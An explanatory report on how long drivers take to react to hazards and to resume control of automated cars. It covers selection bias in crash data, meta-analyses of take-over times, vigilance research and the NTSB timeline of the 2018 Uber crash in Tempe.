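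Leaving these drivers out makes reaction times in crash files look shorter than they should. Suppose that in the worked example the impact comes one second after the last useful moment to respond. Ten drivers who need 3 seconds to respond then crash at 2.5 seconds, before braking. Excluding them lowers the average reaction time for crashes from 2.4 seconds to 2.25.

Selecting crashes raises the average reaction time, while leaving out drivers who never brake lowers it. The 2.2 seconds that Savolainen and colleagues drew from crashes and near-crashes could therefore be too high or too low. Waymo's response-time formula is based on 36 events, which also leave out drivers who never responded.

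### Other filters

Driving studies record too much video for people to watch in full, so software selects moments for them to review. According to Guo and colleagues, the software in the 100-Car study flagged all braking of 0.6 g or more, as well as braking of at least 0.4 g if a collision was no more than four seconds away and the vehicle ahead was close. It also flagged hard swerves and presses of a button in the car. Reviewers checked more than 110,000 flagged moments and confirmed 10,548 events. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes a similar procedure for SHRP 2, in which an algorithm flagged events and experts then checked the video.

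Near-crash datasets that select events by hard braking tend to miss quick responses, because a driver who notices a problem early and slows gently may never reach the braking threshold. A driver who reacts later in the same conflict has to brake harder and is more likely to be included. Records of test drivers taking over from automated cars are also selective, in different ways, and records of AI-agent incidents omit those nobody discovered.

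Researchers also lose responses when they study only braking. Wood and Zhang considered events in which the driver swerved but excluded them because they revealed little about braking. This may be reasonable for a formula that assumes drivers brake, but the remaining data don't describe everyone who faced the hazard, since many drivers, like those in the barrel experiment, steer without braking. Leaving them out could make the average reaction time too high or too low, depending on which drivers steer.

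Start times are another source of error. The shortest response in Wood and Zhang's data is 0.004 seconds, far too short for anyone to see a hazard and brake. Either that driver was about to brake anyway or the event began earlier. The longest response is almost 7 seconds, which may include a long period when braking was unnecessary. In the 100-Car study, an event could start when the brake lights of the vehicle ahead came on, but Markkula and colleagues found that the danger often develops seconds later.

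McLaughlin dealt with this by choosing events with a clear starting point. He selected drivers who had been looking away, apparently unaware of any problem, and who looked back with at most 1.3 seconds left to begin braking at 0.5 g. He found 30 such events, three of them crashes. The drivers took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to begin slowing the car, averaging 0.7 seconds. The starting point is much better, but the figure covers only urgent events in which the driver responded. In some of these events, the brake lights ahead were already on when the driver looked away, so the driver may have been partly prepared.

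Differences in urgency can make drivers appear to react faster in more dangerous conditions. In the 2017 report, average response time was 1.58 seconds in the most severe crashes and 2.64 seconds in the mildest, such as a tyre striking a kerb. Drivers who crashed on unlit roads in the dark averaged 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.11 in daylight. This is probably because hazards on dark roads come into view late and cars are moving faster, so a slow driver hits them before braking and is left out of the average. Darkness itself is unlikely to improve reactions. The figure for unlit roads comes from only 28 crashes.

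The tyre strikes also show how much reaction-time estimates depend on what counts as a crash. SHRP 2 has four levels of crash severity, and tyre strikes are the lowest. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020), which estimates the risk of doing other things while driving, analyses crashes both with and without tyre strikes, and reaction-time studies could do the same.

Finally, these drivers were volunteers. The 100-Car researchers recruited commuters through newspaper advertisements and flyers left on cars, and paid those who used their own vehicles $125 a month. McLaughlin notes that his events lean towards young men and people who drive a lot. SHRP 2 has too many young and old drivers. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) concludes that this made no important difference to its analysis of how the vehicle ahead moves, but the same may not be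 true of how the following driver reacts.

### Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?

Researchers use near-crashes because crashes are rare. The 100-Car study recorded about two million miles of driving but only 69 crashes with complete data, compared with 761 near-crashes. SHRP 2 was much larger, and *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analyses 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes from it.

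Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes. Near-crashes should have the same or similar causes, and they should become more common in the same circumstances. There was some support for the second condition, since each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 percent higher crash rate. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road curvature and road surface.

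The researchers could not directly test whether crashes and near-crashes had the same causes, so they compared the factors present in each event, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. The difference was larger for conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where crashes had 2.93 factors and near-crashes 2.27.

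Pooling crashes and near-crashes gave more precise estimates of how dangerous each factor was, but the estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. Suppose drowsy drivers have 10 crashes and 50 near-crashes, while alert drivers who cover the same distance have 5 crashes and 50 near-crashes. Drowsiness then doubles the risk of a crash but raises the pooled risk by only 9 percent, from 55 events to 60. Pooling hides the fact that drowsiness makes an event more likely to end in a crash.

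Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes are useful when a study has too few crashes, as long as readers treat the estimated risks as minimums. That conclusion is sound for finding risk factors, but it doesn't extend to reaction times, because drivers' reactions are what differ most between crashes and near-crashes. Guo and colleagues identified the absence of a response as the key factor separating many crashes from near-crashes, but said this did not undermine their approach because they were not treating the driver's reaction as a risk factor.

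Pooling crashes and near-crashes also makes the average reaction time depend on how a study detects and classifies events, as well as on the drivers. The 100-Car study has 11 near-crashes for each crash, and the SHRP 2 set has fewer than four. This ratio depends partly on trigger settings and on whether tyre strikes count as crashes.

### Correcting for missing events

Statisticians call data truncated when events outside some limit are missing altogether. If they know the rule that removed the events, they can sometimes reverse it. For a file of crashes, the rule is:

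*f*₍crash₎(*r*) = *f*(*r*) × *G*(*r*) / *P*

Here *f*(*r*) is the share of all drivers in conflicts who respond after *r* seconds, and *f*₍crash₎(*r*) is the same share among drivers who crash. *G*(*r*) is the probability that the available time is shorter than *r*, and *P* is the overall probability of a crash.

Dividing the number of crashes at each response time by *G*(*r*) gives the number of drivers in the original population with that response time. In the worked example, *G* is one third at 2 seconds and two thirds at 3, so the 30 crashes at 2 seconds represent 90 drivers and the 20 at 3 seconds represent 30, both correct. But *G* is zero at 1 second, so none of the 180 fastest drivers crashed, and no calculation can recover their number from the crashes alone. A researcher would have to assume a shape for the whole distribution and use it to estimate the missing part.

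The correction has two other weaknesses. It requires *G*, which describes the time available in all conflicts, including unrecorded ones. It also assumes that response time doesn't depend on the time available, but drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent. A better model would have to estimate that relationship too.

Censored data are easier to handle. Here the event is in the file, but the researcher knows only that the response would have taken longer than some value. A driver who hits the car ahead after 2.5 seconds without braking has a response time of more than 2.5 seconds. Survival models, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include that information. They choose the distribution that makes the following product as large as possible:

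*L* = ∏ *f*(*rᵢ*) × ∏ [1 − *F*(*cⱼ*)]

The first part covers drivers who braked, at times *rᵢ*. The second covers drivers who had not braked by the time the event ended, *cⱼ*. *F*(*c*) is the probability of braking by time *c*. In the barrel experiment, analysts could count the 15 drivers who showed no reaction as taking longer than about 3.4 seconds instead of leaving them out of the percentiles.

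This works if the time at which an event ends gives no information about how slow the driver would have been, beyond the fact that they had not yet responded. Urgent conflicts end sooner and also prompt faster braking, so the model must account for urgency. Swerving needs separate treatment, because a driver who has steered clear may never need to brake. Estimates beyond the longest observed time are guesses, and that range includes drivers who were asleep and would not have responded at all.

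Some researchers have tried to exclude responses that contain a deliberate delay. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) reviews attempts to do this at traffic lights. One team used the most common braking time, which a few long delays hardly affect. Another kept only drivers who were within four seconds of the signal when it turned yellow. Even in this group, drivers who were farther away tended to brake later, so some deliberate delay probably remained. A shorter limit would leave fewer drivers and favor those in more urgent situations.

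### Weights and ordinary driving

Weighting gives more influence to events that are too rare in the data and less to those that are too common. McLaughlin suggests using it to make crashes from a driving study resemble the wider crash population. Wood and Zhang used weights in their 90th-percentile model just to keep drivers with many events from dominating. Weights can correct for age, speed or road type if researchers know how common each is in the population, but they can't make up for a kind of driver who is missing from the data. The correction also works only if the recorded members of each group respond like the unrecorded ones.

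*Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics* supplements weighted crash data with near-crashes that closely resemble a recorded crash, then adjusts the weights to preserve the original mix of crashes. The reasoning is that the same behaviour by the vehicle ahead can end in a crash or a near-crash, depending on how quickly and how hard the following driver brakes. Near-crashes are therefore a good source of information about the vehicle ahead, but they can't replace crashes for studying the following driver.

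SHRP 2 also includes a sample of roughly 32,000 short segments of ordinary driving. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* explains that each participant's share of the segments is proportional to the hours they drove, and that all segments come from driving above 5 mph. The segments show how often drivers are on the phone or looking away when nothing is wrong, which researchers need to know to tell whether phone use is unusually common before crashes. But most of these segments contain no hazard, so there is no emergency response to measure. Using them to estimate reaction times requires assuming what each driver would have done if a hazard had appeared.

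### Simulated and staged events

McLaughlin's simulations make that kind of assumption explicit. He used the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead in 13 rear-end crashes and 70 near-crashes to simulate what would have happened if the following driver had braked differently. For average braking of 0.5, 0.675 and 0.85 g, the computer tried successive starting times until it found the last one that avoided a collision.

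The time available depends on how hard the driver can brake. In about 22 percent of the events where the driver responded, it was too late to avoid a collision with average braking of 0.5 g. At 0.85 g, it was too late in only about 5 percent. McLaughlin also estimated that responding half a second earlier would have prevented 8 of the 13 crashes. For the ten drivers who never braked, he counted an earlier response as braking half a second before impact.

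Simulation removes one selection effect, because the researcher can give every driver, fast or slow, the same conflict. But the conflicts still come from the recorded events, so any bias in that set remains. The method also assumes that the vehicle ahead would have moved the same way whatever the following driver did. McLaughlin adds that a driver who stops sooner might be hit from behind. Researchers must also supply the distribution of response times, so they can use the simulation to see what a given distribution would lead to, but not to determine which one is right.

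Staged events avoid this distortion because the researchers decide who meets the hazard and when, and can count everyone, including people who swerve or do nothing. This works only if the researchers report the people who did not respond and the participants behave as they would on an ordinary trip.

Average times to brake in earlier experiments ranged from 1 to 2.3 seconds, well above McLaughlin's 0.7. He suggests that efforts to keep participants unsuspecting may leave them less ready than drivers in real traffic, although the usual worry is that volunteers are too alert. The hazards also differed. A foam block or barrel in the road is rare and leaves room for a decision, whereas his drivers were following another vehicle and had practised braking behind one many times.

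## How long do drivers take to resume control when warned?

Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control of an automated car after a warning or a sudden hazard, according to a meta-analysis of 129 experiments. Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, partly because researchers gave drivers very different amounts of time to respond.

These experiments mostly concern what SAE calls Level 3 automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and lets the driver do something else, as long as the driver takes over on request. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

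### A typical experiment

In the experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory test while a simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The test, called an n-back task, required them to compare each item with one presented a few steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, the car beeped three times and displayed a message telling them to take over. The car was then about 194 metres from a crash ahead, or seven seconds away at that speed. Participants rated their own performance after each event.

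The seven seconds is the response window, which researchers usually call the time budget or lead time. Seven seconds is a common choice, but *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes an experiment that used 5 seconds, and *Highly automated driving* describes one that used 8.

Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, stop at the driver's first conscious control input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 percent. Others stop when the driver presses a button or puts a hand back on the wheel. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides taking over into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. A driver can press a button having barely begun the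 cognition and decision-making stages, so times measured to a button press are not interchangeable with times measured to a steering input.

### What changes the average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 520 average take-over times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

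They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a handheld device, which comes closest to showing cause and effect. They then correlated average times with the features of every experiment. This uses more data, but makes it hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Finally, they used a mixed-effects model, which combines both kinds of comparison and gives each experiment its own baseline.

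The model predicts the logarithm of take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. In the baseline case, a driver in a Level 3 car with no other traffic nearby is doing a visual task with free hands and hears an urgent request to take over. The predicted take-over time is 2.15 seconds. If the driver is using a handheld device, which has a coefficient of 0.231, the predicted time rises to 2.15 × *e*^0.231, or 2.71 seconds.

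| Change | Average difference within experiments | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Longer window, or low urgency instead of high | +1.35 s | from 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | from 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | from 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| Having other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | from 2.15 to 2.58 s |
| Hearing a request instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s | from 2.66 to 2.15 s |
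| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not estimated |

The within-experiment figures for traffic and sound each come from five or fewer experiments. Vibration shortened responses as much as sound did. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

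The overall average of 2.72 seconds is probably too short for a driver facing a first request, because drivers take over faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from people who had already taken over at least once.

Drivers also take longer to resume control on real roads when they are holding something. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes a German study in which a hidden driver stood in for the automation. In unhurried situations, participants took 3.5 seconds on average to switch off the system when they were playing Tetris on a mounted screen, 5.0 seconds when they were holding a magazine, and 5.1 seconds when they had turned round to search a bag on the back seat. Purely mental tasks slowed drivers in some experiments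 but seem to have kept them alert in others.

### The slowest drivers

Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

Average response times differed widely between two cited experiments. Participants who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Participants who received a request with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Allowing one second more than the average gives a margin of about four standard deviations in the first case and a tenth of one in the second.

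A designer therefore can't set safe windows by adding the same margin to every average. If the standard deviation stays at half the mean, a driver two standard deviations slower than average takes twice the average time, so anything that adds one second to the average adds two seconds for that driver.

The distribution also usually has a long tail of slow responses. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The type of alert can lengthen the tail. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which the 95th percentile rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds because drivers were slow to notice purely visual requests. Response times in *ViE-Take*, a dataset of take-overs, instead follow a symmetrical normal distribution. This may be because it measures the time drivers take to press a steering-wheel button, which may leave less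 room for long delays.

Even a good estimate of the mean and spread of takeover times is little guide to the rarest cases, such as a sleeping driver. Many experiments make this problem worse by excluding drivers who never responded, an omission that also makes reaction times in crash data look shorter than they were. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how long a safe takeover window should be.

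### Do drivers take longer because they have longer?

Drivers who get more time usually use some of it. In the meta-analysis, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to resume control with longer windows than with shorter ones in the same experiment. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers and also found that take-over time increased with the length of the window.

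A newer pooled analysis of 51 studies found a much smaller effect, an increase of 1.8 percent for each extra second, or only about 0.05 seconds on a 2.7-second response. It also linked urgent requests to longer take-over times and heavy traffic to shorter ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. These conflicting results suggest that the estimates depend heavily on which experiments are pooled and how researchers classify them.

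Experiments that tested several windows on otherwise similar events are more informative. Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles lists examples by Gold et al.; Clark and Feng; Dogan et al.; Huang and Pitts; Shahini et al.; and Wu et al. All times in the table are in seconds.

| Experiment | Windows tested | Mean take-over times | Window recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2013 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | at least 7 |
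| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| Dogan, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | at least 8 |
| Wu, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Doubling the window from 4 to 8 seconds in Dogan's experiment added only half a second to the average response time. Clark and Feng's drivers responded slightly faster with the longer window, and Wu's responded faster with 15 seconds than with 11. Within this range, drivers use little of the extra time before they first act. Very long windows, such as the 60-second countdown, seem to have a much larger effect.

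There are at least two reasons for the link. One is that drivers with time to spare choose to check their mirrors, adjust their seat or finish what they are doing. In an experiment by Wandtner and colleagues, participants earned money for each text they finished typing. The request to take over came when they had only a few characters left, 8 seconds before a sharp bend. On average, they carried on with about 70 percent of the tasks and took over with one hand on the wheel.

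The other reason is a selection effect. A short event ends before the slowest drivers respond, as in the barrel experiment. If researchers leave those drivers out, average response times will be longer for longer windows even if people are equally quick in both conditions.

It is therefore risky to set a window from measured times, which partly reflect the windows earlier researchers chose. Recommended windows are also limited by what researchers tested. In five of the six experiments in the table, researchers recommended the longest window they had tested, or at least that long, so the best window could be longer. Liang and colleagues use such recommendations to estimate that drivers should have about 6 seconds left after an average take-over of 2.65 seconds, but this estimate is at most as reliable as the few tested windows it is based on. Earlier reviewers had suggested that a fully distracted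 driver needed at least 7 seconds and that 10 seconds, the figure in the UN rules on automated lane keeping, was adequate.

An experiment could separate the time drivers need from the time they usually take. Researchers would randomly assign each driver a window for taking over, from perhaps 3 to 30 seconds, and hide the hazard behind a lorry so that drivers could not judge from the road how much time was left. Half the drivers would see a countdown. If drivers with a 30-second countdown responded later than those given 30 seconds without one, the extra delay would be a choice to use the available time. Another group could earn a bonus for taking over as quickly as they safely could, which would show how fast drivers can respond.

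Each person would face only one request, so that practice could not affect the results, and the analysis would include those who never responded. Researchers would judge each window by what happened to the car. The time drivers need is the shortest window in which nearly all of them deal with the hazard safely, regardless of when they first touch the controls. Liang and colleagues propose something similar, with windows from very short to excessively long and a score that combines safety with comfort. They expect results to worsen again when the window is too long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Nobody has yet measured how the results change with the length of the window.

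Actual cars may give far less warning than any of these experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which one car asked the driver to take over, on average, 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the quickest average in the meta-analysis.

### From the first action to good control

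Take-over time ends when the driver first acts, which may be long before the driver properly understands the traffic. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) measured part of this delay on a public road in Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees believed the car was driving itself, while a colleague drove it from the back seat with a hidden wheel and pedals. The employees could read or use their phones. After four to six minutes, the car gave them 6 seconds to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel and take over.

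These drivers looked at the road about 75 percent of the time in ordinary driving and 41 percent during automated driving. One second after the request to take over, the figure was 8 percent, because most had looked down at the message on the instrument panel. Their attention to the road didn't return to normal until about 15 seconds after the request, and this hardly changed with practice over four requests. Placing the message higher could probably help, since drivers were looking away from the road just as they were about to become responsible for it.

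Steering seems to take longer to recover. The figure usually quoted is 35 to 40 seconds, which is how long drivers took to hold a steady position in their lane in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues. Awareness of surrounding traffic is harder to time because researchers have to infer it from gaze or drivers' answers. Gold and colleagues judged that awareness was still low when drivers had 7 seconds to take over, although those drivers first acted after 2.89 seconds on average. The 15 seconds from Gothenburg is best read as a minimum, since drivers can look at the road before they understand what other vehicles are doing.

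*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined recordings of 6,206 take-overs during everyday driving in cars with Level 2 assistance. Danger often increased after the driver had acted. The recordings don't provide a take-over time because many drivers acted without any alert.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of the cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

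The reason is partly mechanical. Time to collision changes at the rate:

d(TTC)/d*t* = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

Here *b* is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, time to collision is 3 seconds. It keeps falling until *b* exceeds 10² ÷ 30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, which takes fairly firm braking rather than a first touch of the pedal. The continued fall therefore doesn't show that drivers responded badly, especially as many presumably took over because the gap was closing. But it does mean override latency, which runs until the intervention takes effect, is longer than take-over time.

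Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds of the assistance switching off and three-quarters within 5 seconds. They counted a conflict as over when, for at least a second, the car was no longer gaining on the vehicle ahead or time to collision was back to its earlier level.

The pooled analysis of 51 studies linked shorter take-over times to harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. Urgent situations probably cause both the fast responses and the crashes, so this is not evidence that drivers would be safer if they waited. But it does mean that a short average take-over time is a poor measure of a good design. Most researchers still report little else. Of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed, nine gave time to collision and eight gave a crash rate.

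### What simulators leave out

Drivers may hurry less in a simulator than on the road because nobody can get hurt. The few direct comparisons suggest this depends on the situation. According to Jarosch and colleagues, one team found similar take-over times in a simulator and on a test track when the hazard was critical, while another found that drivers were significantly faster in real traffic when there was no emergency. Simulators may therefore exaggerate take-over times more in non-urgent situations than in urgent ones.

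Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on real roads. Most sessions are short. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, the request came after two minutes of automated driving. Participants had to have slept more than seven hours the night before, and the sessions took place in the morning. These controls are sensible for comparing side tasks, but they exclude tired drivers two hours into a motorway journey.

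Jarosch and colleagues tested longer drives. After 25 minutes of automated driving, participants who had done a monotonous monitoring task took over as well as those who had played a quiz. After 50 minutes, the monitoring group took an average of 2.33 seconds to begin braking and the quiz group took 1.71. Four drivers in the monitoring group and two in the quiz group hit the obstacle. The collisions are too few to prove much, but the 0.62-second difference in braking appeared only in the longer drive, which suggests a real effect that short sessions do not reveal. A ban on side tasks could therefore slow drivers' reactions on long journeys.

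Resuming control is harder after sleep. In a few experiments in the meta-analysis, participants closed their eyes before the request, which added 1.19 seconds to the average takeover time, but closing one's eyes is not the same as being asleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment in which participants could sleep in a reclined seat. The car returned the seat to upright and gave them 30 seconds to take over before it came to a standstill, more than four times the usual seven seconds.

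Participants also know that a request is likely, and many practise taking over beforehand. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second sooner. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has much less reason to expect a request.

Drivers may come to trust automation quickly. *Do you trust me?* reports that, after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when an apparently automated car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. Not intervening was reasonable if the car was already avoiding the hazard. But earlier research links greater trust to longer take-over times, and few experiments last long enough for participants to trust the car as much as regular users do.

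## How long do supervisors take to notice a fault without a warning?

Some supervisors never notice a silent failure, a fault that raises no alarm, so no average can fully describe how long noticing takes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues report test-track experiments in which 21 of 76 drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

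A warning tells the driver when to look. Without one, override latency also includes the time until the driver next checks the road and recognises that something is wrong. Suppose a driver checks every *T* seconds and overlooks an existing fault in a share *m* of those checks. If the fault can begin at any moment, the average time to notice it is:

*T*/2 + *T* × *m*/(1 − *m*)

The first term is the average wait until the next check, and the second adds *T* seconds for every check that fails. A driver who looks up every 10 seconds and never overlooks the fault takes 5 seconds on average to notice it. If the driver overlooks it in a quarter of checks, the average rises to 8.3 seconds. Both delays are several times longer than the roughly one second that an attentive driver needs to start braking. The formula underestimates the delay because it treats checks as independent. Someone who looks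 at a hazard and assumes the car has detected it will probably assume the same at the next glance.

### Vigilance and over-reliance

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of these longer jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

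If these miss rates applied to the driver who checks every 10 seconds, the average delay would grow from 6.9 to 8.5 seconds after half an hour. Checking every 5 seconds would cut it to 4.2 seconds, even at the higher miss rate. How often people look may matter more than how likely they are to notice a fault when they look. But Mackworth's percentages are only a rough guide to driving, because a double jump lasts only an instant, while a hazard on the road usually stays in view and gets bigger.

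Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up attention, whereas others blame boredom and wandering thoughts. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) questioned whether people get worse at detecting signals at all in many of these experiments. Observers who learn that signals are rare may instead become less willing to report one. A rest break might help a tired observer, but it would do little for someone who has learned to expect few signals. Peter Hancock suggested in 2013 that researchers partly create the decline by giving people tedious tasks that they would never choose.

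Supervisors can also miss faults because they rely too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that this over-reliance affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't cure it. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did two manual tasks while an automated system monitored a set of engine gauges. They caught 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied. People whose only task was watching the gauges had little trouble.

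Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling supervisors complacent just because they miss faults. If a system rarely fails, it makes sense to check it rarely, so even a perfectly rational supervisor will miss some. Moray and Inagaki would use the word only for people who check less often than they should. This is a fair point about blame, but a company that gives its supervisors other work and a very reliable system should still expect them to notice faults late, even if they all behave sensibly.

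### Experiments with silent failures

Victor and colleagues had drivers spend half an hour supervising automation that worked almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but there were still 21 crashes. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but did not realise in time that they had to act, and an eye-tracking camera would not have detected this.

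*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning and 75 percent of participants could not stop the car from leaving its lane. Neither this figure nor the 21 crashes measures how many people never intervened, since a driver can also act too late.

In two other experiments, summarised in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), drivers responded more slowly when they were busy or had handed over part of the driving. Louw and colleagues found that drivers doing something else responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed without warning, and strayed out of their lane more. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a failure without warning than in manual driving.

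In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Callum Mole and colleagues varied the urgency of steering failures, measured by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Drivers have a little less time than that to respond, because they must start steering before the car reaches the edge. Response times depended on the severity of the failure and on whether the driver was also doing a mental task, and they varied widely between drivers. When the researchers used these results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, many of the failures ended badly.

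Mole and colleagues used a wide range of failures because people who keep meeting the same few become practised at handling them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every simulated automated drive included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. The researchers changed the motorcycle's position between drives so that participants could not learn where to look. But they told participants that the system was still in development, might cause collisions and would need them to intervene. As in the take-over experiments, participants had good reason to expect a problem, so the design is better suited to comparing how people supervise different systems than to timing an ordinary owner's response.

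Displays may help drivers notice silent failures. Those in *From Awareness to Intent* show which hazards the car has detected and where it plans to go. A driver could then see that the car has not marked a cyclist, or that its planned path runs through one. This helps only if the driver compares the display with the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking down. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

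| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
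| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had also suppressed emergency braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The company relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

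The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The 2-second estimate starts from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The 4-second estimate starts from when the car detected her.

These estimates look conservative. The investigators seem to have taken the time left before impact and subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car covers less distance while braking than at full speed. At 44 mph and the 0.92 g police measured at the site, the car needed about 70 feet to stop. It was 243 feet away when it left the curve, so the driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking hard, or 4.3 seconds from detection. Both figures ignore the short time brakes take to build up force. In either case, she had longer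 than the 1.0 to 1.5 seconds surprised drivers typically take to brake.

She was late because she was slow to look up, not because she was slow to react once she did. About 2.9 of the 3.9 seconds between the end of the curve and the impact passed before she looked up, and she began to steer about a second later. Earlier in the trip, the car had sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. A test of how quickly she responded to alerts would not have shown how she would perform without one.

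Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that its sensors worked ideally, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. A driver would have had roughly 1.4 seconds after the warning to start braking hard, which may have been too little for someone looking at a phone. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

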